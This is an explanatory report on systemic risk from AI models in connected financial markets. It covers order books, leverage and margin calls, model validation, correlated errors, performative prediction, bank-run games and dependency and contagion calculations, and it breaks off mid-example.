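# Systemic robustness of AI models in connected financial markets

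## How AI models are used in markets, and what their error rates measure

Banks, investment funds and trading firms use artificial intelligence (AI) models to forecast prices, advise clients, measure risk and sometimes place trades. The systemic robustness of these models is the ability of the market they share to keep working when some of them are wrong, or when conditions change in ways their builders did not expect. Firms test their models for accuracy, and supervisors check that they do, but these tests cover one model at a time, while a market's stability depends on what all its traders do together. The subject draws on finance, machine learning and the work of central banks, especially the Bank of England, because its Financial Policy Committee (FPC) is responsible for identifying risks to the UK financial system as a whole.

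### From an order to a price

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a running list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices. The highest price a buyer offers is the bid, and the lowest price a seller will accept is the ask. Suppose the book for a share holds offers to buy 300 shares at £99.98, 500 at £99.95 and 1,200 at £99.90, and the lowest offer to sell is at £100.02. The midpoint between the bid and the ask, £100.00, serves as the current price. Many of these offers come from market makers, firms that quote a bid and an ask all day and make their money from the gap between them, the spread.

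A fund now sends an order to sell 1,000 shares at once. The exchange fills 300 at £99.98, 500 at £99.95 and the last 200 at £99.90, so the fund receives just under £99.95 on average, about five basis points below the midpoint (a basis point is one hundredth of one percent). The order also uses up the two best bids, which leaves £99.90 as the highest bid and lowers the midpoint to £99.96. That fall of four pence is the order's price impact. Liquidity is how much traders can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much, and it varies over time. Market makers can cancel their quotes in a fraction of a second, and they have good reason to do so when prices jump, because other traders can profit at their expense by trading against out-of-date quotes.

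Borrowing can turn a price fall into further selling, with or without AI. Suppose a fund uses £10 million of its own capital and £40 million of debt to buy £50 million of bonds. Its leverage, which is its assets divided by its capital, is five. If the bonds lose 4%, they are worth £48 million, the debt is still £40 million, and the capital has shrunk to £8 million, so leverage rises to six. A lender that requires capital of at least 20% of assets will issue a margin call, a demand that the fund add cash or cut its position. The fund must find £1.6 million or sell £8 million of bonds, a sixth of its holding, into a market that has just fallen. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), market intelligence suggests that hedge funds cutting their leverage contributed to a recent rise in French government bond yields, which rise when bond prices fall.

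### What the models decide

People who speak of "AI trading" may mean any of several technologies, and these do quite different jobs.

Statistical forecasters are the most familiar type. An analyst fits an equation or a neural network to past data. The fitted model then uses inputs such as recent returns, company earnings or the balance of buy and sell orders to estimate the expected return over the next minute or month, the likely volatility, or the chance that a borrower defaults. The forecaster does not trade. A separate rule, usually written by people, turns the forecast into a position, for instance by buying whenever the forecast return exceeds the cost of trading.

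Trial-and-error learners choose the action directly. The standard example is Q-learning, in which a program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. For a market-making program the situation might be its current stock of shares and the width of the spread, the action a pair of quotes, and the reward its profit less a penalty for holding too much stock. After every step the program corrects its estimate:

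Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the situation that follows. The max term is the value of the best action a′ available there, γ discounts later rewards, and α sets how far a single experience shifts the estimate. With an old estimate of 2, a reward of 1, a best next value of 3, γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1, the new estimate is 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 2.7 − 2), or 2.17. Over many thousands of updates, the program comes to favour the actions that have earned the highest rewards, and those rewards depended on how the other traders behaved while it was learning. It has no error rate in the forecaster's sense, because nobody supplies it with correct answers.

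A large language model (LLM) learns from text. It can read a central bank statement, an earnings call or a client's instructions, reason about them in words and propose a trade. With software tools and permission to use them, it becomes an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions, such as checking a price, sizing an order and sending it, with limited human approval. An LLM agent has the widest discretion of the three technologies because it chooses which information is relevant as well as how to respond. Its behaviour is also the hardest to establish, because the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs and the provider, the company that supplies the underlying model, may change that model. Tom Mutton, a director at the Bank of England, told MPs in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that understanding when a model has changed is one of the most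 difficult parts of controlling it.

Firms can chain these tools together, with an LLM scoring news stories, a forecaster using the score as one input and a learner deciding how to split the resulting order. The newer tools, generative AI (models that produce text, code or images) and agents, have spread quickly. Respondents to Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) reported wider use of them than of reinforcement learning (the family that includes Q-learning) or time-series methods. One likely reason is that providers sell them ready-made. Most of that use is outside trading, however, and four of the industry's five most common applications are back-office functions.

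### How a firm validates one model

The basic test of a model is its accuracy on held-out data, which is data not used to fit it. For example, the builder might fit the model to the years 2015 to 2022 and then score it on 2023 and 2024. The held-out period should come after the training period, because otherwise the model can use information that would not have been available at the time of the forecast. The test is meant to catch overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in past data that will not recur. The error rate is the share of wrong predictions for a model that predicts direction, and usually the average squared difference between forecast and outcome for one that predicts a number.

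A low error rate does not guarantee a profit. A model that predicts the direction of a price correctly 53% of the time, and gains 10 basis points when right and loses 10 when wrong, earns an average of 0.53 × 10 − 0.47 × 10 = 0.6 basis points a trade before costs. Buying at the ask and selling at the bid in the order book above costs about 4 basis points, so the model loses about 3.4 a trade on average. Another model is right only 45% of the time but gains 30 basis points when right and loses 15 when wrong. It earns an average of 5.25 basis points a trade before costs and about 1.25 after them.

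For this reason firms also run a backtest. They have the model trade on historical prices as if they were live, subtract costs, and record the profit, its variability and the largest fall from a previous peak. Backtests can also be overfitted. A researcher who tests 200 worthless strategies and accepts any that clears the usual 5% threshold of statistical significance should expect ten to pass by luck. Validators therefore want to know how many strategies the researcher discarded, as well as how the chosen one performed.

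Loss limits are the last layer of protection. The firm caps position size, daily loss or orders per second, and halts the model or calls in a person when the model reaches a cap. These limits bound the firm's loss whatever the cause of the error, provided the firm can still exit its position at a tolerable price.

Supervisors expect roughly this discipline and some independence in applying it. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, describes meetings with chief risk officers that covered overfitting, explainability, independent validation and the monitoring of models in use. However, in the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants said that validation based on understanding how a model's inputs map to its outputs would not be sustainable as generative AI and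 agents spread. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes.

All of these tests rest on two assumptions. The first is that the future will resemble the held-out years. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC who worked in financial markets during the 2008 crisis, cited mortgage securities as an example to the Treasury Committee. Their high ratings depended on a low correlation between the underlying mortgages, which rose sharply when borrowers across the United States got into trouble at the same time. Those who lost the most had mispriced the correlation and had also failed to see how much depended on it. Hall is concerned that AI models may likewise contain parameters that matter little in one market environment and a great deal in another. Such a model would score well on a held-out sample from calm years.

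The other assumption is that the market would have behaved the same way whatever the model did. A careful backtest deducts five basis points when the fund sells its 1,000 shares, but it still assumes that everyone else's orders would have stayed the same. That is reasonable for one small trader, but much less so for a large one or for many small ones acting alike.

### How far use has gone

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), provides the most detailed recent count for the UK. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% used agents to support decisions that people make, 46% used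 agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% used agents with conditional autonomy, which need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had broadly autonomous agents, which can initiate and execute actions in real time with limited human involvement. The categories overlap because one firm can use several types of agent.

Firms use AI less for trading than for other purposes. No more than 9% of respondents used agents, or planned to within the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) likewise said that trading firms mostly kept autonomous AI to lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese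 news report that draws on the Financial Times.

Participation in the survey was voluntary, as the law firm Burges Salmon (2026) noted when it opened, and the answers were self-reported. The survey covers only firms that the Bank or the FCA regulates, so it can miss a hedge fund run from abroad whose trades move UK bond prices. The Bank uses separate market-intelligence meetings to hear from firms outside its remit. Comparisons over time are also unreliable. The share of firms using AI rose from 75% in 2024 to 86% in 2026, but Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys, and that the results describe the participating firms rather than the whole sector.

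Each percentage counts firms regardless of their size, which is a bigger problem for assessing market stability. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the ten respondents with the most AI systems accounted for 43% of all systems in the survey and 62% of those rated highly material. One large bond dealer among the 2% would affect prices more than dozens of small insurers among the rest. The figures for agents are also a poor guide to how much trading is automatic, since a statistical forecaster connected to an execution program can trade all day without a person approving each order and may not be counted as an agent. Hall told MPs in 2025 that quantitative and high-frequency market making would probably be among the first areas to adopt cutting-edge AI, and that this was already happening.

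### The official view of present danger

At that hearing, in October 2025, Hall said that the AI that firms had already adopted posed no systemic risk, that the dangers under discussion were "hypothetical future worlds", and that the FPC's job was to watch for them. The Treasury Committee later described the Bank's stance as "wait and see". Breeden rejected that label in her April 2026 letter. She repeated that firms had not adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but added that risks were likely to increase, potentially rapidly.

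In November 2026 the FPC still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited, as Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported. It also warned that widespread use could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond, even if every system worked as intended. Earlier that month, Hall had named collusion, greater volatility and a threat to liquidity among the dangers of autonomous trading agents, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026).

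These statements are compatible, because the reassuring part concerns how much authority firms have handed over to AI so far. The survey and the Bank's conversations with firms are decent evidence of that, within the gaps already described, but they provide very little evidence about how a market would behave once firms had handed over much more.

Hall's account to the Treasury Committee shows why good models are only partly reassuring. One of the two risks Hall described there begins when traders with an excellent model win more and more of the market, others give up, and a single kind of model comes to dominate. Hall compared this to Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 after the Asian crisis and Russia's default. "Their model did not become wrong", Hall said. The fund's positions were far too large, and prices moved away from fair value before they could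 come back to it.

The same problem can occur on a smaller scale in the order book. Ten funds hold the share, and each has a validated model that sells 1,000 shares on the same signal. Every backtest assumed a sale at about £99.95. When the signal comes, the funds try to sell 10,000 shares, but the book holds bids for only 2,000. No model has malfunctioned and no firm has skipped a test, so the question is why the market can fail when every model passes its tests, and what sort of test would have given warning.

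## Defining reliability for a market of many models

To get a warning of the failure in the order book, someone has to write a requirement for the whole market and test all the funds' models together against it.

### Writing the requirement

Central banks already have a similar goal, financial stability, but it is too broad to test. BCL's *Main concepts*, a guide from the Central Bank of Luxembourg, repeats the European Central Bank's (ECB) definition of financial stability as a condition in which the system is "capable of withstanding shocks and the unravelling of financial imbalances". The ECB (2024) accepts that no single measure can capture every dimension of this condition. A testable requirement must specify which outcome has to hold, over what period, under which shocks, and who is responsible for it.

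In a trading market, the most important outcomes are that prices stay near fundamental value (what an asset is worth given its future income), traders can still buy and sell under stress, and forced sales do not trigger more forced sales. Each outcome needs its own limit because one can hold while another fails. For example, if every market maker withdraws, the last traded price may still be near fundamental value even though nobody can sell at it.

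The period matters because averages hide bad days. If a price is 0.5% away from fundamental value on 249 days of the year and 20% away on one, the annual average is still below 0.6%. Stating the size of the shocks is not enough. Danielsson (2026), an economist at the London School of Economics, argues in his teaching slides, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the state of the system matters more. A cyber attack on a calm day is a costly incident, but the same attack on 16 March 2020, when investors were scrambling for cash at the start of the pandemic, would have amplified a crisis.

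A usable requirement might therefore specify a test in which false news knocks 5% off share prices within a minute, on a day when funds' leverage is at a five-year high and market makers are quoting half their usual volume. In at least 99 of 100 such trials, prices must return to within 2% of fundamental value within an hour, a £1 million sale must cost no more than 50 basis points throughout that hour, and automated selling must add no more than two percentage points to the initial fall. These figures are invented, and anyone writing a real requirement would derive them from the losses the market can bear. Fundamental value is known exactly only in a simulation, so in a live market the assessor has to estimate it or use a substitute, such as how much of a sudden fall reverses by the next day.

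Responsibility should go to whoever can see the problem and act on it. A firm can answer for its own leverage and order sizes, and an exchange can answer for its trading halts and the obligations it places on market makers. Neither can see all the firms' positions, so a supervisor has to be responsible for the combined result.

### One error rate, four different markets

Suppose 100 firms trade the same shares, and each firm's model mistakenly decides to sell on 5% of days. The example leaves out mistaken purchases because they would partly cancel out the mistaken sales. The market can absorb 29 mistaken sellers in a day, but 30 or more cause harm.

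If the errors are independent, the binomial formula gives a chance of about one day in a thousand trillion that this happens. If all 100 firms use one model, they all err on the same 5% of days, and the market suffers harm about 12 times in a year of 250 trading days.

Most real markets lie somewhere in between. A common way to model them is to give each firm a daily score with a shared part and a private part:

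X = √ρ · M + √(1 − ρ) · Z

M stands for conditions that affect every firm that day, Z for the firm's own luck, and ρ for the strength of the link. M and Z are standard normal variables (bell-shaped, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). A firm errs when its score falls below −1.645, which happens on 5% of days whatever the value of ρ.

Once M is fixed for the day, the firms' errors are independent, and each firm errs with probability

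Φ( (−1.645 − √ρ · M) / √(1 − ρ) )

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. In a large group, the share of firms that err will be close to this probability. It reaches 30% when the expression inside Φ equals −0.524. Solving for M gives the level of common conditions at which harm begins:

M = (−1.645 + 0.524 · √(1 − ρ)) / √ρ

With a link of 0.2, the threshold is (−1.645 + 0.469) / 0.447, or −2.63, and M falls below it on about 0.4% of days. With a link of 0.5, the threshold is (−1.645 + 0.371) / 0.707, or −1.80, and M does so on about 3.6% of days.

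| Link between firms | Chance that a given firm errs when another has | Days with 30 or more errors | Such days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | practically none | 0 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.4% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 3.6% | 9 |
| One shared model | 100% | 5% | 12 |

The large-group step leaves out the variation that remains with only 100 firms. Including it raises the two middle figures to about 0.6% and 3.8%.

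A validator at any one of these firms would find the same 5% error rate in every row. Pairwise comparisons would not look alarming either, since with a link of 0.5 a firm is still right three times out of four on days when another has erred. An analyst who computed the error correlation from a record of right and wrong days would also get a figure lower than the link, about 0.2 for a link of 0.5 and only about 0.06 for a link of 0.2. This difference matters when reading the correlations that researchers have measured between LLMs. Better individual models can make up for a strong link, but every firm would have to cut its error rate from 5% to about 1.3% to bring the market with a link of 0.5 down to the harm rate of the one with 0.2.

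The calculation's main weakness is that it treats ρ as a single constant. An analyst will estimate ρ mostly from calm days, but it can rise sharply on the turbulent days that matter. The mortgage securities that Hall described had the same problem, and banks priced them with much the same formula.

### Three routes to failure

The example covers markets where many firms go wrong at once for the same reason. *The concept of systemic risk* (ECB, 2009) describes this as one of three forms of systemic risk, which can occur separately or together.

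Contagion starts in one place and spreads. Depositors may see a run on another bank and conclude that their own is weak. In a trading market, one fund's model sells by mistake, the price falls, and other funds have to sell to satisfy their lenders even though their own models made no error. Contagion can therefore bring down a market even when its models' errors are independent. The links that carry it are often useful in ordinary times. Banks that lend to one another can cover each other's temporary shortages of cash, but the same loans spread losses when the whole system is short of cash.

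In common exposure, one shock hits every firm at the same time, as a recession hits banks, so it doesn't need to spread from one firm to another. With AI models, the shock could be a corrupted data feed, a faulty update from a provider, or market conditions absent from all the models' training data. The 100-firm calculation measures this route.

The remaining route is slower: imbalances build up over years in which borrowing and similar bets keep paying off, until a small event makes investors pull back together. According to the ECB's survey, these imbalances grow because investors treat each other's purchases as information and copy them, fund managers whose pay depends on beating the market are reluctant to stray far from it, and rising asset prices increase the collateral against which everyone can borrow. A forecaster fitted to those years will have little evidence of danger in its data.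 Daily error counts will not reveal the problem, so an assessor has to track positions and leverage over months.

The routes reinforce each other, because a common shock weakens firms and so makes them more vulnerable to contagion. Danielsson cites August 2007, when quantitative funds running the same strategies unwound them together. The funds had built up similar positions, and each fund's sales hurt the others.

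### Forecasts that change what they forecast

So far each firm's error rate has been a fixed number, but in a market it changes because traders act on forecasts and their trades move the price. Researchers use the term performative prediction for predictions that affect the outcomes they predict. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this effect made it impossible to forecast the economy with theory and statistics alone. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a forecaster could in principle find a forecast equal to the outcome it causes. In machine learning, *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) credits Perdomo and colleagues (2020) with noticing that standard training assumes the data come from a fixed source that predictions do not affect. A lender breaks that assumption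 when it charges more to borrowers whom its model rates as risky, because the higher charges make them more likely to default.

Feedback can flatter a model. *Performative Market Making* (2025) describes a price s that drifts towards r, the valuation produced by a widely used model:

ds = ε (r − s) dt + σ dW

Here ε is the strength of the pull and the last term is random noise. Suppose the model values a share at £110 when its fundamental value is £100. As more traders adopt the model, the price moves towards £110 and the model's forecasts look more accurate. Each firm's measured error falls, while the market's tracking error (the average distance between price and fundamental value) rises.

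More often, perhaps, feedback ruins a good forecast. Weather does not respond to forecasts, but if a public forecast offers an easy profit, traders will pursue it until their own buying has removed it, as *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) explains. Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, works through a case. In past data the price change equals a signal H, with variance 1, plus noise with variance 0.25. A bold model forecasts H in full and a cautious model forecasts a quarter of it. On past data the bold model is clearly better, with an average squared error of 0.25 against 0.81. Traders then start to act on the forecasts, and their orders push the later price change the other way:

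price change = H − 1.35 · α · forecast + noise

where α measures how widely traders have adopted the model. When α is 1 and everybody follows the bold model, the price change becomes −0.35H plus noise, so the price tends to move in the opposite direction to the forecast. The bold model's error rises to 2.07. If everybody follows the cautious model instead, the error is 0.42. The ranking reverses once α passes about 0.44, which means that a firm choosing by backtest would pick the worse model for a crowded market.

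Schmitt proves that if past data do not include the model's trades, they are consistent with feedback of any strength, so collecting more of them does not help. A firm can estimate the feedback by varying its own actions, for example by splitting orders into slices of random size or by introducing the model to some accounts before others. Schmitt's guarantee for this method covers only short horizons and assumes that price impact grows in proportion to order size, whereas in real markets it grows more slowly.

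Ordinary testing remains adequate where the model's trades barely move prices. This depends on how much money follows the model, so a very complex model trading small sums may need no special treatment, while a simple rule that directs a large share of the market does. Good calibration is not enough to show that a model is reliable. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives examples of forecasts that perfectly match the frequencies they help to produce but explain none of the variation in outcomes.

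### Run or stay

Feedback of this kind does not require the models to take account of one another, although the theory that gets the most attention in this field assumes that they do. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) argue in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* that AI will probably make ordinary days calmer and extreme events worse.

In the model, many small investors, some human and some AI, each decide whether to run (sell or withdraw funding) or stay. The system's resilience θ, between 0 and 1, is the share of investors who can run before a crisis follows. Staying costs c and brings in b if there is no crisis, while running pays nothing either way. Each investor has only a noisy private estimate of θ.

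The noise makes the problem solvable. If everyone knew θ exactly, "all stay" and "all run" could both be stable outcomes. With slightly different estimates a single cutoff remains, and investors run when their estimate falls below it. Economists call such a problem a global game, and *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) applies the same framework to coups, which also succeed only if enough people join. An investor exactly at the cutoff considers every share of runners from 0 to 1 equally likely, so the chance that the system survives is θ. Staying is then worth b·θ − c on average. That is zero at

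θ* = c / b

With c at 2 and b at 5, the threshold is 0.4. A system that could withstand a run by 35% of investors fails anyway, because nearly all investors run.

Danielsson and Uthemann add AI to this in three ways. One is better information, which doesn't change the threshold. Poor estimates lead some investors to run when the system is sound and others to stay when it is not. With precise estimates, almost all investors make the same choice, so fewer sell needlessly above the threshold and more run below it.

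Common data can do more damage when public information is precise enough relative to private information. The single cutoff then disappears, and the same conditions can end in calm or in a run, depending on what investors expect each other to do. The paper argues that AI systems would make this more likely because they learn from similar data with similar methods.

Speed moves the threshold itself. Suppose a human who tries to run succeeds with probability p, an AI always succeeds, and AI makes up a share μ of investors. Then

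θ* = (c / b) · [ (1 − μ) · p + μ ]

With c/b at 0.4 and p at 0.5, the threshold is 0.2 when all investors are human, 0.3 when half are AI, and 0.4 when all are AI. A system with a resilience of 0.25 is safe in the first market and fails in the other two.

The result depends heavily on p. If human sellers already get out nine times in ten, the threshold rises only from 0.36 to 0.40, and p may well be that high in electronic markets for liquid shares. The effect should be larger where selling is slow, as it is for many corporate bonds. The equations also leave out the incentive to act first, which is central to the verbal argument and exists even without AI. Danielsson recalls that when the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion. In the model, all investors choose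 at once, and the payoff from running is the same however many others run. Including the incentive would require sequential moves and a falling price. Because the model has no prices, it also cannot forecast volatility, so the prediction of calmer days is an interpretation of the fall in needless runs.

The theory also assumes that AI acts as a rational maximiser. Trading firms want this from their systems, but it is doubtful that LLMs behave this way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which models played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at least as much as typical human players over 100 rounds, whereas GPT-4 stopped cooperating for good after a single betrayal. These models are several generations old, so the particular results may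 not apply to newer ones. More broadly, the review finds that strategic skill varies between models and that extra information in the prompt easily sways them. Such variety would make a market less uniform than the theory assumes, unless most firms use the same model or give it the same alarming news. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) provides a more direct test by having LLM agents play the run-or-stay game itself, with 15 depositors at a bank that can pay everyone in full, with interest, if they all stay.

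### The European committee's account

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) take a broader and less formal view in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, written for the academic advisory committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. They expect AI to help institutions manage their own risks, investors allocate their savings, and supervisors spot trouble earlier and run more varied stress tests. AI could also narrow the gap between well-informed and poorly informed traders. It could help identify rare extreme events, but it could also miss them. In their view, the risks come from how firms choose to use the technology and are not inherent in it.

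The committee lists five sources of systemic risk. Three correspond roughly to the ECB's routes: interconnectedness (contagion), common exposures, and leverage, which makes booms and busts larger. Another is liquidity mismatch, where an institution owes money at short notice but holds assets it cannot sell quickly. The last is lack of substitutes, which neither the 100-firm example nor the run-or-stay model includes. If many firms depend on one AI provider and its service stops, they can all lose a critical function on the same day, even if no model made a bad forecast.

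Cecchetti and colleagues then identify which of the five sources each of eleven features of AI could worsen. The difficulty of monitoring AI systems could worsen all five, while the concentration of providers and the uniformity of models could each worsen four. In a shorter paper with the same title, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026) single out these three features along with speed and excessive trust. Trust matters because good results in calm years encourage people to hand more decisions to AI and take more risk, so an imbalance builds up.

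The paper maps possible channels without assigning them probabilities, and it notes that a feature affecting two sources could be more dangerous than one affecting four. Its evidence on uniformity also shows that the problem is older than AI, since four suppliers already hold more than half the market for financial risk management systems. The paper observes that flash crashes, the sudden falls linked to algorithmic trading, have so far done limited damage because prices recovered quickly and few institutions suffered. That record gives some reason to doubt that faster trading alone will cause a crisis, but it comes from programs with much narrower tasks than an AI agent that manages a bank's cash.

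The committee considers existing policy tools "likely sufficient" if regulators recalibrate them. Yet it also says that provider concentration and model uniformity may require fundamental changes beyond the current framework for regulating financial firms. The two statements are hard to reconcile for anyone worried about joint errors, because uniformity distinguishes the harmful rows of the table from the harmless ones.

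The committee's account also shows why a requirement for the whole market is hard to assign to any one authority. Financial regulators supervise particular kinds of firm, and the EU's AI Act mainly protects individuals. The providers' models may create the link between firms, but the providers are not financial institutions and are mostly based outside the EU, so the authorities responsible for its financial stability cannot regulate them. Those authorities can still set rules for the banks and funds that use the models, provided they can find out which firms use which models. Danielsson warns that supervisors who adopt the same few models as the firms will miss the same things. When every institution then reports the same assessment, officials may take the agreement as evidence that it is right.

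## Mapping what models and firms share

In the 100-firm example, the market came to harm about once a year or nine times a year, depending on how strongly the firms were linked. To estimate the strength of that link, a supervisor first has to find out what the firms have in common. They can do this with a dependency inventory, a list of the outside suppliers, rules, assets and lenders that each model's trading relies on.

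### Building the inventory

Each line of the inventory covers one model in one use. For example, a fund may use the same LLM to summarise research and to propose trades, which would take two lines. An error in the trades matters far more to the market, but the research use is still listed because institutions can share a technology's risks even when they use it for different tasks. Weistroffer (2026) found this in *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*, a study for the ECB. The assessor records seven items for each use.

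| Item | What to record | What usually takes a supervisor to see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Seller, underlying model, version | Which rival firms use the same model |
| Cloud host | Operator, region, backup | Which firms would stop together in an outage |
| Data feeds | Source, delay, fallback | How much money follows one feed |
| Risk rules | What triggers a sale, and how large it is | How many firms would sell at the same point |
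| Holdings | Long and short positions, days needed to sell | The combined position of all funds |
| Lenders | Debt, collateral, margin terms | Total lending against the same assets |
| Clearing houses | Contracts cleared, cash posted | Margin calls due from many firms on one day |

A clearing house stands between buyer and seller, guarantees the trade and demands cash from both as security. Hedge funds borrow mostly from prime brokers, bank desks that also hold the funds' assets and process their trades.

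The assessor then turns the lists into a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each supplier, feed, rule, asset and lender, and marks every dependency. Each column should total the money the models manage as well as the number of models. Suppose four small funds with £200 million between them use one news feed, while two large funds with £1.8 billion between them use one provider's model. The feed is the bigger shared dependency by number of funds, but nine times as much money depends on the provider.

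The grid also has to include each supplier's own suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's Claude models through their clouds, and these sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Three banks that buy from three different clouds may therefore be using the same model. Anthropic also relies on these three companies for computing power, so a bank that buys directly from Anthropic still depends on them indirectly.

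Frimpong's *Model Monoculture Risk* (2026) adds two types of shared dependency that do not look like technology and that an assessor could easily overlook: workflow tools that standardise how firms pass decisions up the chain, and control templates that firms copy from each other to satisfy regulators. Frimpong argues that strict rules can push firms towards the same ready-certified products, which improves each firm's controls but makes the firms more alike. The paper makes this argument conceptually and does not measure the effect.

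A firm can fill in most of its own rows, and the FPC expects at least that much. In July 2026 the Bank of England reported that the FPC had called on market participants to understand the size, concentration and interconnections of their exposures. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA also expects firms to know how far they rely on a single model.

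The provider row is often the hardest to fill in. In the 2026 UK survey, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding to oversee AI systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for systems they had bought, according to Lewis Silkin. For the most important bought-in systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract, as Legal 500 notes. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of this group of firms and regulators, which the Bank convenes, complained that they had limited information about model design, performance changes and update schedules. Vendors often changed their products at short notice, so an inventory needs a date on every entry. An "unknown" is also worth recording, because a supervisor who finds the same one at 50 firms knows which provider to ask about it.

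No firm can compute the column totals, because it cannot see its rivals' rows. A supervisor can demand those rows, but only from firms it oversees. A prime broker can see its own clients' positions but has commercial reasons not to share them.

### Measuring concentration

The standard summary of a column is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

It equals 1 when one supplier has the whole market and 1/n when n suppliers have equal shares. Squaring gives large suppliers most of the weight. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, a simulation study of AI investment advice, calculates it for two markets. In September 2026, worldwide use of consumer chatbots was split 80.5, 10.9, 5.9, 1.8 and 1.0%:

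0.805² + 0.109² + 0.059² + 0.018² + 0.010² = 0.66

Business spending on model access in December 2025 was split 40, 27, 21 and 12%. Squaring these shares and adding them gives a concentration index, H, of 0.29. Kohli reports 0.28, which is the result if the last 12% belongs to many small providers instead of one. The reciprocal, 1/H, is the number of equal-sized providers that would give the same concentration. It is 1.5 for the chatbot market and about 3.4 for the business market. US merger guidelines published in 2023 treat a market as highly concentrated when H is above 0.18.

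The result depends on what the assessor counts as a supplier. Suppose four advice platforms each have a quarter of the clients, so that H is 0.25. If three of them run on the same underlying model and the fourth runs on another, the shares by model are 75% and 25%, and H is 0.625. Kohli considers the 0.66 for chatbots conservative because several consumer products run on the same models. But that figure could also overstate concentration in trading, because it is based on shares of chatbot use. Most conversations have nothing to do with investment, and a bank's trading desk is more likely to buy model access through the business market.

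The index also treats different providers as unrelated, although their models may behave alike. A high value does not establish that the whole market will lose more in a crisis. In Kohli's simulations, provider concentration did not predict market-wide losses. The index is more useful for estimating how many firms a single provider's failure would affect.

### Following losses from firm to firm

Concentration describes only one column at a time. An assessor has to use the links between rows to find out what happens after one firm fails, and there are two standard calculations for this.

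One deals with unpaid debts. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, start from the fact that a firm's ability to pay depends on whether its own debtors pay. Each firm i pays the smaller of what it owes and what it has:

pᵢ = min( Lᵢ , eᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼᵢ pⱼ )

Here L is the firm's total debt, e is its assets outside the network, and aⱼᵢ is the share of firm j's debts owed to firm i. The procedure starts with every firm paying in full, finds the firms that cannot, cuts their payments to what they have, and repeats until no new firm defaults.

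Suppose firm A has £40 million and owes B £60 million. B has £30 million besides what A owes it, and owes C £80 million. C has £10 million besides what B owes it, and owes outside investors £75 million. If everyone paid, B and C would be solvent, but A can pay only £40 million. That leaves B with £70 million, so B defaults too. C receives £70 million, pays its investors in full and has £5 million left instead of £15 million.

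The calculation is exact if the assessor knows all the debts, and it shows which firms would fail and in what order. It also shows why this channel alone is often mild. A's £20 million shortfall wiped out B's £10 million of capital and took £10 million from C, so the network spread the loss without adding to it. The basic model leaves out the legal costs of bankruptcy and forced sales, either of which would increase the combined loss.

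The other calculation covers forced sales and doesn't require the firms to owe each other money. In *Vulnerable Banks*, Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar (2015) assume that a bank sells assets after a loss to return to its target leverage, that its sales lower prices, and that everyone else who holds those assets also loses money. As in the earlier margin-call example, a fund with a target leverage of five has to sell assets worth four times its loss.

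Take two funds that both keep their leverage at five. Fund A has £20 million of capital and £100 million of assets, with £60 million in a corporate bond and £40 million in shares. Fund B has £10 million of capital and £50 million of assets, all in the same bond. Neither fund owes the other anything. Each £1 million of bond sales lowers the bond's price by 0.4%.

1. The shares fall 10%. A loses £4 million, which leaves £96 million of assets and £16 million of capital, so its leverage rises to six.
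2. To return to five, A must sell £16 million of assets. It sells in proportion to its holdings, which means £10 million of bonds and £6 million of shares.
3. The bond falls by 10 × 0.4%, or 4%.
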